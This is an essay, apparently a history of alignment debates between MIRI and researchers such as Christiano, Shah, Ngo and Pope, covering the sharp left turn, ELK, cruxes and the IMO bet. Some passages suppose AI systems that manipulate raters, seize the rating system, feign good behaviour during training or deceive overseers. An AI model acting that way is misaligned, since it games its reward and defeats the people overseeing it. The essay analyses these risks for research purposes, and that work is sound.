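Shimi thought most alignment researchers tried far harder to explain why their work should matter than Yudkowsky and the older MIRI ever had. He said blanket dismissal didn't help anyone fix the flaws Yudkowsky saw, and left newcomers believing nobody was doing valuable work. He had mentored three people who thought they needed much more mathematics before they could do anything relevant, though they could already think well about alignment. Other researchers had written to tell him they felt Yudkowsky had dismissed their results without even a comment.

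Bensinger replied that Yudkowsky had called the work fake, not the people. He took Yudkowsky's main claim to be that everything done so far, including MIRI's own research, was wildly insufficient to prevent human extinction. He thought the social pressure against saying such things was partly why many scientific fields are unhealthy.

Shimi listed as promising the research of Wentworth, Hubinger, Armstrong and Christiano, and work on language models at EleutherAI, an open research group. Bensinger pointed out that Yudkowsky had named Christiano and Armstrong as doing unusually good work, that MIRI paid for some of Armstrong's research and employed Hubinger, and that Yudkowsky had asked him to publicise one of Wentworth's posts. Four of the five therefore already had some form of approval from MIRI.

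Eight months later, Soares put Hubinger's plan and ELK in his lowest class. This fits Bensinger's explanation that MIRI's praise was relative, meaning that work could be among the best in the field and still fall far short. It also counts against the suspicion that Soares favoured MIRI's own people, since Hubinger had been one of them.

Shimi partly accepted the correction. He had thought Yudkowsky believed the work was worthless and the researchers were only pretending to care. He now took Yudkowsky to mean that the work might be interesting but didn't bring a solution significantly closer. He added a note to his angriest comments asking readers to insert "I feel like" before his judgements.

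His first reading was still understandable. People who call work fake usually mean that somebody is faking, and seven months later Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that nearly everyone in the field picks problems where they can appear to succeed. That is a claim about how researchers choose their work. If Yudkowsky meant only that the work was insufficient, he could have said so and avoided much of this quarrel.

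Shimi also wrote that MIRI had contempt for experimental work, which Bensinger, who worked there, called obviously false. A third commenter replied that an outsider could honestly come to believe it, because MIRI's public research was mostly about logic and decision theory, it had abandoned a machine-learning agenda, and Yudkowsky frequently said that nearly everyone doing machine-learning work was pursuing a dead end. Bensinger agreed that explaining MIRI's views was mostly MIRI's job.

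Another participant explained that the wording mattered because an experimental researcher can do nothing to satisfy MIRI if it dismisses experiments on principle. If it dismisses most current experiments because it thinks it can already predict their results, she can design one whose result it can't predict. Yudkowsky's interest in a project at Redwood Research, an alignment laboratory, supports the second reading. Redwood was training a model to be nonviolent, and he thought researchers might discover what the model had learned instead.

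Another commenter described the disagreement by predicting that someone at MIRI would find almost any experimental result less informative about alignment than he would. He offered to bet on this. Bensinger said he would make the same prediction, though he wasn't sure how much of the gap came from pessimism about experiments and how much from pessimism about alignment. The two sides still disagreed about the value of experiments, but both now accepted the same description of their disagreement, which is what an ideological Turing test is supposed to produce.

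Shimi took the upvotes on his first comment, and private messages from people who shared his annoyance, as signs that he had been right to voice his frustration. Bensinger replied that people might have upvoted the comment because they shared Shimi's feelings, or because they believed his inaccurate claims.

### Readers who found the posts insulting

Such complaints grew louder in June 2022. The first section of *AGI Ruin* contrasts the real problem with "various easier modes that some dream about", but doesn't name the people it means. A reader commented on Christiano's reply that the problem with Yudkowsky's recent posts was how insulting they were, not how pessimistic, and suggested that an editor remove the insults.

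Another commenter worried more about what people would stop publishing. A researcher had mentioned making a private list of disagreements with *AGI Ruin*, many of which matched Christiano's. Yudkowsky asked why the list was private and urged people to speak, especially if they thought they had solutions. The commenter replied that people stop proposing plans when a respected figure writes that they can't do original work and that he is tired of refuting their plans. In the commenter's view, almost everyone except established figures like Christiano would conclude that they should keep quiet, even if they believed they had a solution.

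If this is true, it weakens Raemon's defence of Soares, because commenters can't correct a survey if they are afraid to comment. Those who corrected Soares's portraits were mostly established researchers, which fits the worry, but they were also the people he had portrayed. A second researcher who disagreed with *AGI Ruin* hadn't written a rebuttal because he thought Yudkowsky's whole framing of values and learning was so mistaken that he didn't expect one to be useful. Someone who had written down thoughts about alignment for years without posting them suspected that ordinary reasons, such as feeling like a learner with nothing to add, kept more people silent than fear did. These are a few personal accounts, and nobody had counted the people who stayed quiet. Someone responded to the worry by opening threads for half-baked safety ideas on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum.

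Yudkowsky's bluntness also had defenders. One reader said more measured writing doesn't convey that everyone may literally die, and guessed that the bluntness did more good by alerting people than harm by causing panic and despair. Another said Yudkowsky was the first person they would ask to evaluate their plans, because he so obviously wasn't trying to look professional or impressive.

Christiano understood both positions and wasn't sure about the net effect. He agreed that the danger called for urgency, but put the risk of losing control of the future in this way at about 20%, far below 99.99%. One reader, who had guessed that his figure could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, was relieved. Yudkowsky's recent posts had left several people this reader knew feeling quite low. The reader couldn't have worked out Christiano's estimate from an urgent tone alone, because people at 20% and at 99%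 can both sound urgent.

Soares was gentler than Yudkowsky and apologised for skipping most of the researchers' feedback. But he also likened people who hope somewhat clever training will work to those who think an AGI only needs a compassionate upbringing, and said both were walking into razor blades. Cotton-Barratt did not seem offended. In the comment where he said Soares had misdescribed his work, he also called the post before the survey one of his favourite pieces on alignment from anywhere.

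Kalish did find the survey alienating, because it used the word "dignity". The word recalled an April Fools' Day post in which Yudkowsky proposed that people aim to die with dignity. Kalish said the post had caused months of bad mental health. Kalish also objected to the goal itself, arguing that if aiming for dignity ever differs even slightly from aiming to survive, people should aim to survive.

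Bensinger apologised for the distress. He thought the phrase motivated some people and demoralised others. If Soares and Yudkowsky kept using it, he suggested, someone could publish instructions for making a web browser replace it with something sillier. Replacing the phrase might have spared Kalish the reminder, but it would not have answered the objection to the goal.

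## What each side said would change its mind

The complaints about tone did not stop people from saying what would persuade them. After listing ways an AI might gain abilities, Christiano made four guesses about where he and Soares disagreed:

1. Soares thinks one of the ways on the list is much worse for ARC than Christiano does.
2. Soares has some other way in mind.
3. Soares doesn't think anyone can write down a bad example, but he has a reason to expect bad ones.
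4. Soares doesn't think any single problem is fatal, but he thinks the list is too long for researchers to get through.

Christiano asked for either a description of a way an AI might think that would make ELK difficult, or a much more precise argument that the unknown ways of thinking are far worse for ELK than any that people can describe. A description would resolve the disagreement if either of his first two guesses was right, and an argument would resolve it if the third was. If the fourth was right, neither would help much, because someone would have to estimate how much work the whole list requires.

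### What would count against ELK

Xu wrote that ARC was comfortable with not understanding much of what its AI was thinking, as long as it could get answers to the narrow set of questions needed to judge how good an action's consequences would be. An AI whose thoughts nobody understands is therefore not automatically a counterexample. Soares's observer, who loses track of a primate's reasoning about topology, might still have all the information ARC needs. A better counterexample would be a reporter that stops telling the truth about a missing diamond after the AI learns to think in a new way, even though the AI knows the diamond is gone.

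Christiano also denied that ELK would break down when humans can no longer explain why an AI's thinking works. He gave an example he called silly, in which ARC might favour whichever reporter needs the least computation. That rule might fail for other reasons, but it doesn't use human explanations, so there is no particular reason to expect it to fail when humans can't provide them.

To change Christiano's mind by pointing to abilities that come from outside gradient descent, Soares would have to name a search method that is harder to align than gradient descent and show why. Christiano considered gradient descent one of the hardest search methods to align, and ARC tried to avoid solutions that depended on its details. He said he was looking for other search methods that would cause trouble but didn't yet know of any.

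An argument about unknown cases is harder to make. Researchers can only write down cases they have thought of, and those may be the easy ones. That is a reason to expect unknown cases to differ somewhat from known ones, but Christiano wanted a reason to expect a difference large enough to make ELK fail.

A commenter on ARC's side of the argument asked whether Soares and Yudkowsky would still be pessimistic if the stakes were low, meaning that no small number of mistakes could do serious harm and developers could correct errors as they appeared. An answer might have narrowed the dispute, but the commenter was frustrated at never getting a clear one from either man. The commenter suspected that the main disagreement would remain, because a sharp left turn might also stop a reporter from generalising from questions humans can answer to questions they can't. If so, better protection against a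 single catastrophic error would not resolve the disagreement.

### What would persuade Soares

Soares named two things that might change his mind, apart from a superintelligence arriving without a sharp left turn. One was a technical understanding of intelligence that undermined his model. The other was seeing AIs pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, but he described these only as ones he would hopefully know when he saw them. Nobody else can tell whether an AI has passed such a threshold, whereas even a rough list written in 2022 would have given other people something to check.

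Under the survey, Lauro Langosco tried to get a more specific answer. He asked what would change Soares's mind about whether there would be a turn at all, and about whether good behaviour, or people's ability to interpret an AI, would survive it. He suggested smooth scaling laws for in-context learning as one result that might. In-context learning is when a model picks up a new task from the text it is given, without any change to its parameters. A scaling law describes how performance improves as models get larger or receive more training.

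Bensinger replied by quoting the footnote where Soares gave his general conditions. The footnote doesn't mention scaling laws, so Langosco got an answer to his general question but not to his example.

His example was a good one to ask about. In-context learning gives a model new abilities without gradient descent, which is the possibility Soares had raised against ELK. If it improved smoothly, developers might be able to predict how much of it to expect from the next model. But a smooth improvement on one measure can produce an abrupt change on another. Suppose that a dangerous task takes twenty steps and the AI has to get every one right:

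| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 99% | 82% |

Someone who measured only single steps of a task would see steady progress while the AI went from almost always failing the whole task to usually completing it. Langosco asked for "some good measure" of in-context learning, which would have to track the abilities that worry Soares. Even that measure would not show whether the AI's alignment kept up with those abilities.

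Soares had proposed an exchange of training methods to Ngo and Shah, but he put it off until "some other time" because he didn't want to delay the post further. Shah thought other questions mattered more. He didn't claim that his methods dealt with a sharp left turn, so a comparison would mostly have confirmed what they agreed on.

### What a qualifying plan would look like

Thomas Kwa asked Soares what form of plan would qualify. The survey and the comments under it already contain much of an answer. Soares wrote that a method good enough to build his diamond-making AGI would be an enormous advance. Such a simple goal would be enough because he thinks working out how to aim an AGI at anything is harder than working out where to aim it.

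The diamond task is an imperfect test because a plan could pass it without helping with alignment, or fail it despite helping. One commenter expected ordinary gradient descent to be enough, because diamond is such a natural concept that an AI would keep it after discovering deeper physics, just as people kept the concept of an apple after discovering quantum mechanics. But they didn't think this would help with alignment, since human values and corrigibility are much more fragile concepts. Another commenter pointed out that the right method might depend on which goal developers want to instil, so researchers could make real progress on teaching an AI human values and still have no simple way to build a diamond maximiser.

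A third commenter, a self-described layman, wanted to know why the task was supposed to be so hard and tried to write a plan for it. The plan was to start with a language model, remove its references to programming and machine learning, and train it to make diamonds in many real and simulated worlds, some with different subatomic physics. The AI would make a little at first and ask humans whether it was really diamond. Partway through, the commenter considered that the most important abilities might come from a process inside the AI that training doesn't control. The commenter had seen this argument before but said they only now understood its force. Someone else added that the plan kept assuming that training an AI on a task gives it the intended goal, when a deceptive AI could wait until training was over.

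This exchange supports both Soares's argument and Christiano's method, because the commenter came to see the point of the argument by working through a specific plan and finding the step where it might fail.

In a separate post, people at MIRI said they would be happy with a plan that left some details vague, since a full justification is hard to write and might reveal how to make AI more capable. But they wanted something much more concrete than a promise to build AGI first and be especially careful afterwards.

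Wentworth gave a more technical answer when someone asked what an ambitious interpretability agenda would involve. He wanted three things from it:

- The tools keep working when the architecture, the training method or the AI's own concepts change, without a large new investment each time.
- They reliably connect structures inside the AI to things humans understand, where most tools find only loose correlations.
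- They come with some guarantee that no important or dangerous thinking bypasses those structures.

One commenter warned that someone who understands each of a hundred parts may still not understand the system they form. Neural networks are a good example, because single neurons and weights are very simple. Another commenter pointed out that any guarantee about a single network could miss much of the planning, because an AI might persuade a more capable system to act, or build successors that do most of the thinking, outside the network the tools examine.

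Wentworth also corrected Soares's claim that Wentworth was mostly working on a description of human values, saying he had never spent much time on it. He was studying how minds represent abstractions, and he wanted claims that people could test on many existing systems and theorems that extended those claims to new kinds of system. This was close to the approach that Soares had praised and thought nearly abandoned.

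Armstrong said that all his methods would fail if an AI couldn't come up with any way of extending what it had learned about its goal that humans would survive. He wanted the AI to generate several possible extensions and then select among them, for example by being conservative or by asking humans. Soares had used Armstrong's own words, but Armstrong apologised for again failing to explain the work and said that getting an AI to ask for labels was only a minor part of it. Researchers can begin to test Armstrong's condition on image classifiers, as he was doing, but Soares would still ask whether the results apply to an AGI.

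### One natural structure or many

Shah traced most of his disagreement with Soares to the claim that highly capable thinking has roughly one natural structure. He summarised his plan as giving overseers as much power as possible to detect problems in what an AI does and how it reasons. If there is only one way to be highly capable, and it is dangerous, overseers can object to the AI's reasoning but can't train the AI to reason more safely without making it less capable.

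The dangerous structure he had in mind was an expected utility maximiser, an agent that always takes the action with the best average outcome by its own standards. If capable AI only takes this form by default, overseers could penalise such reasoning and get a capable AI of another kind, which Shah found quite plausible. If capable AI can take no other form, his approaches would have to succeed wildly to help. Interpretability, for instance, might in theory lead people to master intelligence, though he and Soares both thought this unlikely.

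Shah's crux also depends on what the one natural structure is. A commenter who defended Drexler argued that modularity is more common than rational agency and that developers should make use of it. Modules are easier to oversee, the commenter said, because people can watch what passes between them, much like making three plotters communicate only through a chat service that someone else can read. If modularity is the one natural structure, Shah's approaches might work well, so the existence of such a structure threatens his plans only if it is also hard to oversee.

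The commenter acknowledged giving little justification for these statements. Many successful systems are modular, but that doesn't show that the most capable minds will be. Better evidence could come from work like Wentworth's. Shah would have a reason to move towards Soares's view if very different systems developed the same internal structure and a theorem explained why, and Soares would have one to move towards Shah's if researchers could train equally capable systems with different structures. Neither result would be conclusive, because new structures might appear only at higher levels of ability.

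Shah said he cared a lot about whether the sharp left turn was likely and wanted more work on the question. Ngo had given Soares's view about a 20% chance. He didn't know how far past human level an AI would get before the turn happened by default, so he thought there was probably more leeway than Soares did. Someone who became certain the turn would happen could still share much of Ngo's hope if they expected it to come late.

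### Evolution or a human lifetime

Soares bases much of his confidence on human evolution, so another way to change his mind would be to show that evolution is the wrong comparison. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, argued that developers should pay far more attention to how individual people acquire their values.

Pope wrote that evolution shaped people's goals only indirectly, through the way they learn and the brain circuits that reward them. Once someone knows how a person learns, what the person finds rewarding and what environment the person lives in, knowing about evolution doesn't help predict the person's values. Pope thought that learning within a person's lifetime resembled AI training much more closely than evolution did. It also offers far more data, since there are billions of people with different brains and upbringings, but the human species evolved only once.

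Pope gave individual human learning a weight of about 66% as evidence about how an AI's goals will relate to its training. He gave evolution about 4% and all other sources about 30%, and said he hadn't considered these figures very deeply. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much they matter. Suppose that evolution suggests a 90% chance that an AI's goals will come apart from what its developers wanted, individual learning suggests 20%, and everything else suggests 50%. With Pope's weights, the average is

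0.66 × 20% + 0.04 × 90% + 0.30 × 50% = about 32%.

Swapping the weights on evolution and individual learning raises the average to about 75%, so two people could agree about what each comparison suggests and still disagree about alignment.

Pope also thought that people's values would survive a large gain in ability. He considered it very unlikely that someone who loves dogs would get rid of them after suddenly gaining great power over the future. He allowed that it would depend on the person, since many people would ruin themselves by recklessly modifying their own minds.

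A commenter replied that human lives are also full of misalignment. For example, a gay man grows up in a hostile environment, learns to present himself as heterosexual, and waits until he has enough power to leave. The environment changes his behaviour but not what he wants. The commenter also thought most dog lovers would give up dogs under enough pressure to optimise for what they ultimately want.

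Another participant answered that Pope's comparison includes a person's reward circuits as well as the environment, and that people often don't pursue what those circuits reward. Most people would refuse to press a button that maximized their reward but killed everyone. The participant thought this kind of misalignment was good because it lets people care about things in the world, including one another. As for the dog lover, the commenter had said only that most people would give up dogs. Some might not, and even more people would keep caring about their families.

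The button is a problem for developers who hope to choose an AI's values by choosing its rewards. If an AI learns as people do, it may end up with stable values that differ from anything its developers rewarded. Pope's comparison therefore offers more reassurance that an AI's values will last than that anyone can choose them, and Soares considers choosing them central.

No human life contains a leap as large as the one from chimps to humans. People become much more capable as they grow up, but beyond that range Pope relied on a thought experiment. Evolution is only one case, but it includes the leap. Giving evolution a weight of 4% may be reasonable when asking how training shapes values, but it seems too low when asking what happens to those values after a sudden leap in ability.

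One commenter objected that culture began to matter before humans, since chimps also seem to depend on skills they learn from others. The commenter also argued that the human case depends on a bottleneck in animals, whose genes pass on almost nothing that a parent has learned. Culture gave humans a way around this bottleneck, which has no clear equivalent in large language models. The commenter asked Soares to make the argument without the bottleneck or explain why the comparison still holds. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* contains an improved version of the evolution analogy, with reasons for both reassurance and concern, so even a better analogy may not settle the matter.

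### Which conditions people could meet in time

Some of these conditions require only a good argument, and others require an AI that would be dangerous to build.

| What would change someone's mind | Whose mind | Could anyone provide it before very capable AI exists? |
|---|---|---|
| A way of thinking on which ELK fails | Christiano | Yes, on paper |
| A precise argument that unknown cases are much worse | Christiano | Yes, if there is such an argument |
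| A training method that he can't show would fail | Soares | Yes, on paper |
| A technical understanding of intelligence that undermines his model | Soares | In principle, but he expected it to take very long at the old pace |
| Thresholds of ability passed without a sharp left turn | Soares | Partly, if he says which thresholds |
| Evidence that capable thinking has one natural structure | Shah | Partly, from theory and comparisons of existing systems |
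| Evidence of how an AI's values change as it becomes more capable | Pope and his critics | Only for levels of ability that AIs have already reached |
| How far past human level the turn comes | Ngo | Theory might help, but observation would come too late |
| Superintelligence without a sharp left turn | Soares | No |

Before a superintelligence exists, it would be easier to make Christiano more pessimistic than to make Soares more optimistic. A single convincing counterexample could show Christiano that ELK fails, and he asked for one. But however many examples ELK survived, Soares could still think that the cases nobody has described are worse. Reassuring him by then would take a theory that covers those cases, a method whose failure he can't predict, or an AI that passes a threshold he hasn't yet named.

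## Methods tried for settling the disagreement

Besides replying to each other's posts, both sides tried more organised ways to settle their differences. They debated in front of readers, bet on a forecast, and invited outsiders to do some of the work. The earliest of these attempts began almost a year before Soares's survey.

### The conversations of late 2021

From September to November 2021, Yudkowsky debated researchers from other organisations in chatrooms. Soares moderated Yudkowsky's conversations with Ngo. Christiano, Shah and several others joined later. The transcripts, which MIRI published almost unedited, total nearly 200,000 words.

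According to MIRI's index, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued mostly about "pivotal acts", actions that stop any later AI from destroying the world, and about whether an AI capable of one could be safe. Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about whether AI would improve steadily or take people by surprise and become world-changing very quickly. Shah and Yudkowsky discussed why alignment might generalise less readily than abilities, an idea that became the premise of Soares's critique.

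Yudkowsky thought any AI powerful enough for a pivotal act would have to be a "consequentialist", meaning that it searches through possible courses of events and selects ones that score well. Ngo wasn't sure this idea was clear enough to predict anything, so he asked for impressive predictions that someone had derived from it in advance. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) reprints the argument that followed. Yudkowsky said this standard suits Newton's theory of gravity, which led to the discovery of Neptune, but not probability theory, which people trust without being able to name a similar success. Ngo replied that he wanted predictions mainly because they help to distinguish clear ideas from evocative metaphors. He compared hearing from Yudkowsky that something followed from consequentialism to hearing from the investor George Soros that something followed from Soros's theory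 of reflexivity.

Yudkowsky is right that nobody should judge calculus by its discoveries. But his argument also depends on the empirical claim that the first very powerful AIs will be consequentialists, and Ngo could reasonably ask what else that claim predicts. Barnett was still asking MIRI for novel predictions in 2024, so their exchange revealed a disagreement about evidence but did not settle it.

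On 6 November, Shah emailed Ngo and Yudkowsky a summary of their debate and asked them to check it before he published it in his newsletter. This was close to an ideological Turing test, and he didn't pass at the first attempt. Yudkowsky objected to the phrase "main argument", because he had chosen the argument to answer Ngo's questions. He also rejected a sentence saying that catastrophe would follow unless people found a way to constrain an AI's goals, because it ruled out other solutions. Shah had written that Yudkowsky found it "plausible", though unlikely, that narrow AI could do better alignment research than humans. Yudkowsky said it was not plausible, although he had previously called the idea one of the more plausible miracles anyone could specify in advance. Ngo disowned the claim, which Shah had attributed to him, that narrow AI could save the world but couldn't destroy it.

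Shah corrected the summary over a few emails before it appeared, so his readers never saw the mistakes. Soares could have done the same for more of his survey, though he had more people to write to and Shah had a transcript to work from.

### The question Yudkowsky came back to answer

Shah and Yudkowsky lost time in their conversation over what Yudkowsky meant by prediction. He had asked whether a future language model that does science would contain a small goal-directed mind that aims at prediction. At 15:02, Shah decided that Yudkowsky had meant predicting human text, as developers train such models to do, rather than predicting some part of reality, as scientists do. At 15:21, Shah concluded that his first reading had been right.

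Shah also asked why a powerful AI would have bad goals, and this question led to more progress. He accepted that such an AI would reason about consequences and could cause a catastrophe if its goals called for one. He complained that people often answered by assuming a bad goal and then showing that a capable AI would kill people to achieve it, which is circular. He listed four better arguments, including that only a tiny fraction of possible goals are aligned, and asked whether Yudkowsky was relying on those or on something else.

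Yudkowsky had run out of energy, but he didn't want the series to end with a major question unanswered, so he came back and gave two kinds of reason. One was the argument from human evolution that Soares used the following year. The other concerned human feedback. Suppose that people rate videos of events as good or bad, and developers train an AI to produce events that get high ratings. People make systematic mistakes, so an AI that learns exactly what determines the ratings will learn the mistakes too. It will find that it can get higher ratings by manipulating the raters or seizing control of the rating system. More experiments won't correct this, because the AI has already learned its objective perfectly.

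This second reason doesn't depend on a sharp left turn, because the danger comes from the AI pursuing exactly the goal that its training specified. It is also concrete in the way Christiano later asked Soares to be, since a researcher can look for a training method that avoids this failure. ARC was working on a closely related failure, in which the reporter says whatever a human would believe. Shah had already listed a version of this reason among his four arguments, so he mainly learned from Yudkowsky's answer which arguments mattered to Yudkowsky, rather than learning a new one.

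Shah also suggested that a crux might be whether arguments about an AI's internal mechanisms are more trustworthy than arguments about what its training selects for. Yudkowsky compared alignment optimists to alchemists who hope for a single metal that shines like gold, is as hard as steel and heals like flesh. He said such alchemists can stay hopeful only while they don't know what produces each property. Shah denied that reasoning about selection is the same as combining attractive properties at will, but he deferred the question.

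### Explanations of the deadlock

After the last conversation, participants and readers discussed the whole series on LessWrong in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. One reader thought Yudkowsky spoke from a "mainline", a coherent story about how the future will go, while his opponents often said things that were merely not absurd. Christiano answered that he had a broad probability distribution over possible futures, and that neat stories that fit everything usually don't work well. He thought he and Yudkowsky differed somewhat in how they reasoned, but more in how they communicated.

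A commenter who shared Yudkowsky's outlook said a complete story is useful because people who reason about properties separately can lose track of which ones are incompatible. Someone might claim to imagine a number that is both odd and even, but pointing out that 7 is odd and 14 is even wouldn't show that such a number can exist. The commenter wanted optimists to describe at least one hopeful future in detail, to show that all its properties are compatible.

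Another participant in the discussion asked Ngo, Christiano and Shah for that. One person replied with a link to a document written in a single sitting a couple of years earlier. Its author still endorsed the general idea but said it barely discussed the mechanisms underlying intelligence, which were the main subject of the disagreement. The request was a fair test, and this answer didn't really meet it.

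One of Yudkowsky's opponents was told by someone else that people should find the holes in their own proposals instead of leaving the job to Yudkowsky. The opponent replied that this misdescribed what happened, and reported trying to break their own proposals, disagreeing with Yudkowsky's diagnoses of them, and usually not asking him because the answer was unlikely to be useful. If opponents don't accept Yudkowsky's diagnoses, he can reject any number of their proposals without persuading them that the next one will fail.

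The discussion narrowed one dispute. Yudkowsky says humanity needs a pivotal act, while others talk about developing a cheap way to align AI, persuading everyone to use it, and regulating the few who don't. A commenter who favoured the cheap method expected Yudkowsky to call it a pivotal act achieved by magic. The two sides would then no longer disagree about whether the world needs a pivotal act, only about whether anyone can make alignment that cheap and perhaps whether people would be sensible enough to use it. The commenter said their discussions with Yudkowsky ended up on those questions anyway.

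### How far Ngo moved

On 12 November, Ngo wrote that the debate had moved him about 15% of the way towards Yudkowsky's position. Most of that shift came from Yudkowsky's arguments about how hard it would be for people to coordinate, so the arguments about alignment itself moved him less than 7.5% of the way. To take invented numbers, if Ngo had started at a 30% chance of catastrophe and Yudkowsky was at 95%, Ngo would have ended at about 40%, and the alignment arguments would account for less than half of that ten-point rise.

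This is a real change, and Ngo had no obvious reason to exaggerate it. But it is one person's rough estimate of how much his own views changed, and most of the change concerned politics. Ngo found Yudkowsky's core intuitions about intelligence fairly plausible but didn't think they were strong enough to support so much of the argument.

He suggested that people try to inhabit Yudkowsky's view deeply enough to derive its conclusions themselves, then look for new explanations that would lead to clearer cruxes. He didn't recommend more debate, because he expected it to run into the same differences over how far to trust abstractions. The conversations may have had a less useful effect on some readers. One said that years of reading about alignment had left them with an intense distrust of any research agenda, though they weren't confident they could find the flaws in one.

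### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky also looked for forecasts on which they disagreed, and settled on one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly competition for school-age mathematicians with six very hard problems. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 would win a gold medal there, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which under his rules was usually the sixth.

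Christiano and Yudkowsky bet credibility, measured in bits. A forecaster gains one bit on a rival by assigning twice the probability to what happens. Christiano invited Yudkowsky to raise his probability so that he could win more credit. Yudkowsky didn't change it, so Christiano treated it as exactly 16%. The table shows what each result would mean for someone who had trusted the two men equally.

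| Result | Yudkowsky's probability | Christiano's probability | Credit | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wins gold | 16% | 8% | 1 bit to Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky 67%, Christiano 33% |
| No AI wins gold | 84% | 92% | About an eighth of a bit to Christiano | Yudkowsky 48%, Christiano 52% |

A commenter thought that moving from trusting the two men equally to trusting the winner twice as much was far too strong a reaction, because neither had spent much time on the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved that advice to a footnote. Even if each win did justify doubling relative trust in the winner, one bet would have little effect. Someone who began by trusting Christiano ten times as much as Yudkowsky would need to see Yudkowsky win four independent bets before trusting him more.

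Christiano also said in advance how a gold medal would change his views. He might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff, in which AI becomes enormously powerful very quickly, from 30% to 50%. To be consistent, he would also have to lower the two probabilities slightly, to about 24% and 28%, if there was no gold medal. Stating the updates beforehand made it harder for him to dismiss the result afterwards.

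He said the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He didn't think it was much evidence about deep facts of intelligence, or about whether progress is smooth in areas where many people are working, since few people had invested in machines that prove theorems. He and Yudkowsky were also optimistic about similar methods.

### How the bet turned out

Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced Google DeepMind's result in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* on 21 July 2025, two days after OpenAI published its own. Simon Willison noted in a blog post of the same title that both companies' systems scored 35 points out of 42 by solving the first five problems and failing the sixth.

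A former jury member at a similar competition had warned about such a score in 2022. The juror pointed out that the five easiest problems of the 2015 Olympiad were of types that suit machines, so a specialised program could have earned 35 points that year without coming close to solving the sixth. Christiano had also allowed for this possibility, saying that if an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, he would change his views in the same direction but by somewhat less.

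The bet's wording nearly made it hard to settle. Yudkowsky had once spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, but the final terms required an AI built before the Olympiad. On the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, traders argued over whether a newer model could win the bet by solving the 2024 problems. One feared that Christiano or Yudkowsky might announce that the bet had come true in spirit but not by its letter. Christiano said he would judge it on the 2025 Olympiad alone. The market closed in December, and a commenter under Christiano's post reported that it had resolved to yes with Christiano's confirmation.

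The bet therefore produced an answer that the loser accepted, which the conversations never did. But it was about the speed of progress. Someone could consistently agree with Yudkowsky about the Olympiad and with Christiano about ELK, since an AI's ability to prove theorems doesn't show whether it would report a missing diamond. The win also doesn't set Yudkowsky apart from most people in the field. One commenter guessed in 2022 that most deep learning researchers would have given an even higher probability than Yudkowsky's 16%. Christiano wished that Yudkowsky had been the one with the more unusual view.

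Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a better bet but found no clean disagreement that would resolve in time. Christiano wanted claims that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that Yudkowsky could also make some surprising predictions. Yudkowsky said he had already named several things that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including a four-year doubling of the world economy before the world ends and a developer spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano was willing to bet on fast economic growth, but under his terms Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end. Christiano didn't expect anyone to spend $10 trillion on training a model until after humanity had already faced the risk from misaligned AI. He added that worldviews are usually "modestly undermined" rather than falsified.

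The two men's theories differ most about events that, like Soares's warning signs, would come too late to be useful. Their theories barely differed on the questions they could settle by 2025, and a commenter complained of having lost track of the original disagreement.

### Inviting outsiders

ARC had opened its builder-and-breaker game to outsiders by offering prizes for ELK proposals. But everyone who entered had accepted that ELK was worth solving, so no entry could have answered Soares's doubts about the agenda as a whole.

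In December 2022, MIRI asked outsiders to critique OpenAI's alignment plan. OpenAI planned to train AI systems using human feedback, train them to help people evaluate other AI systems, and eventually use them to do alignment research. Rob Bensinger, in *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with the plan but strongly supported OpenAI's decision to publish it. They were considering writing a critique at some point, but wanted readers to write their own first, and to do it so well that MIRI's would be superfluous.

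Soares presented this as a chance to take away MIRI's "annoying" claim that everybody would be dead without its staff to point out flaws. Yudkowsky asked readers to disclose if they were repeating something they had heard from someone at MIRI. The design suited a dispute about whole agendas because, if people with no connection to MIRI find the same flaws in a plan, the flaws probably don't depend on MIRI's way of looking at the problem.

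Most of the people who answered were not independent in that sense. One spent about two hours on a list numbered up to thirteen, from which he or she had deleted a point at random as a reminder that no such list is complete. The writer sorted the points by where they came from:

| Origin | Points |
|---|---|
| The writer's own, as far as he or she knew | 3 |
| Taken more or less directly from MIRI | 3 |
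| Unclear | 7 |

The writer guessed that they might have found two or three of the seven unclear points even if MIRI had disappeared six years earlier. On that estimate, five or six of the thirteen points didn't depend on MIRI's recent work. Another respondent named the sharp left turn and relied on it.

One of the points borrowed from MIRI was that OpenAI should state its assumptions, publish predictions that could show them to be false, and change course if they were. Barnett later demanded almost exactly the same of MIRI. The demand is reasonable in both cases, though a company building the technology has more need to meet it than a group warning about it.

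Another reader framed the problem with OpenAI's plan in terms of probability, arguing that an intelligent AI that knows its developers are selecting for good behaviour will behave well whether or not it is aligned, so they learn nothing from its good behaviour. Someone replied that OpenAI seemed to expect models to become useful research assistants long before they could recognise that they were being trained or work out that deception would benefit them. The two sides can study existing models to see which of those abilities comes first.

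A third reader, who spent about three hours on the task and found it surprisingly hard, arrived at the same question. This reader expected that an AI would need a good understanding of other minds to do research on deception, and that such an AI could also reason about its own training and start to deceive. The reader was less confident about this than about any other part of the critique.

A member of OpenAI's alignment team thanked the critics and wrote a longer defence of the plan, without expecting it to persuade most of them. When readers asked what MIRI's own plan was, Bensinger answered that it didn't currently have one for solving alignment. MIRI had committed fully to its research directions of 2017 to 2020, then concluded that they were progressing too slowly. He thought a plan was crucial for organisations trying to build AGI, which MIRI wasn't trying to do.

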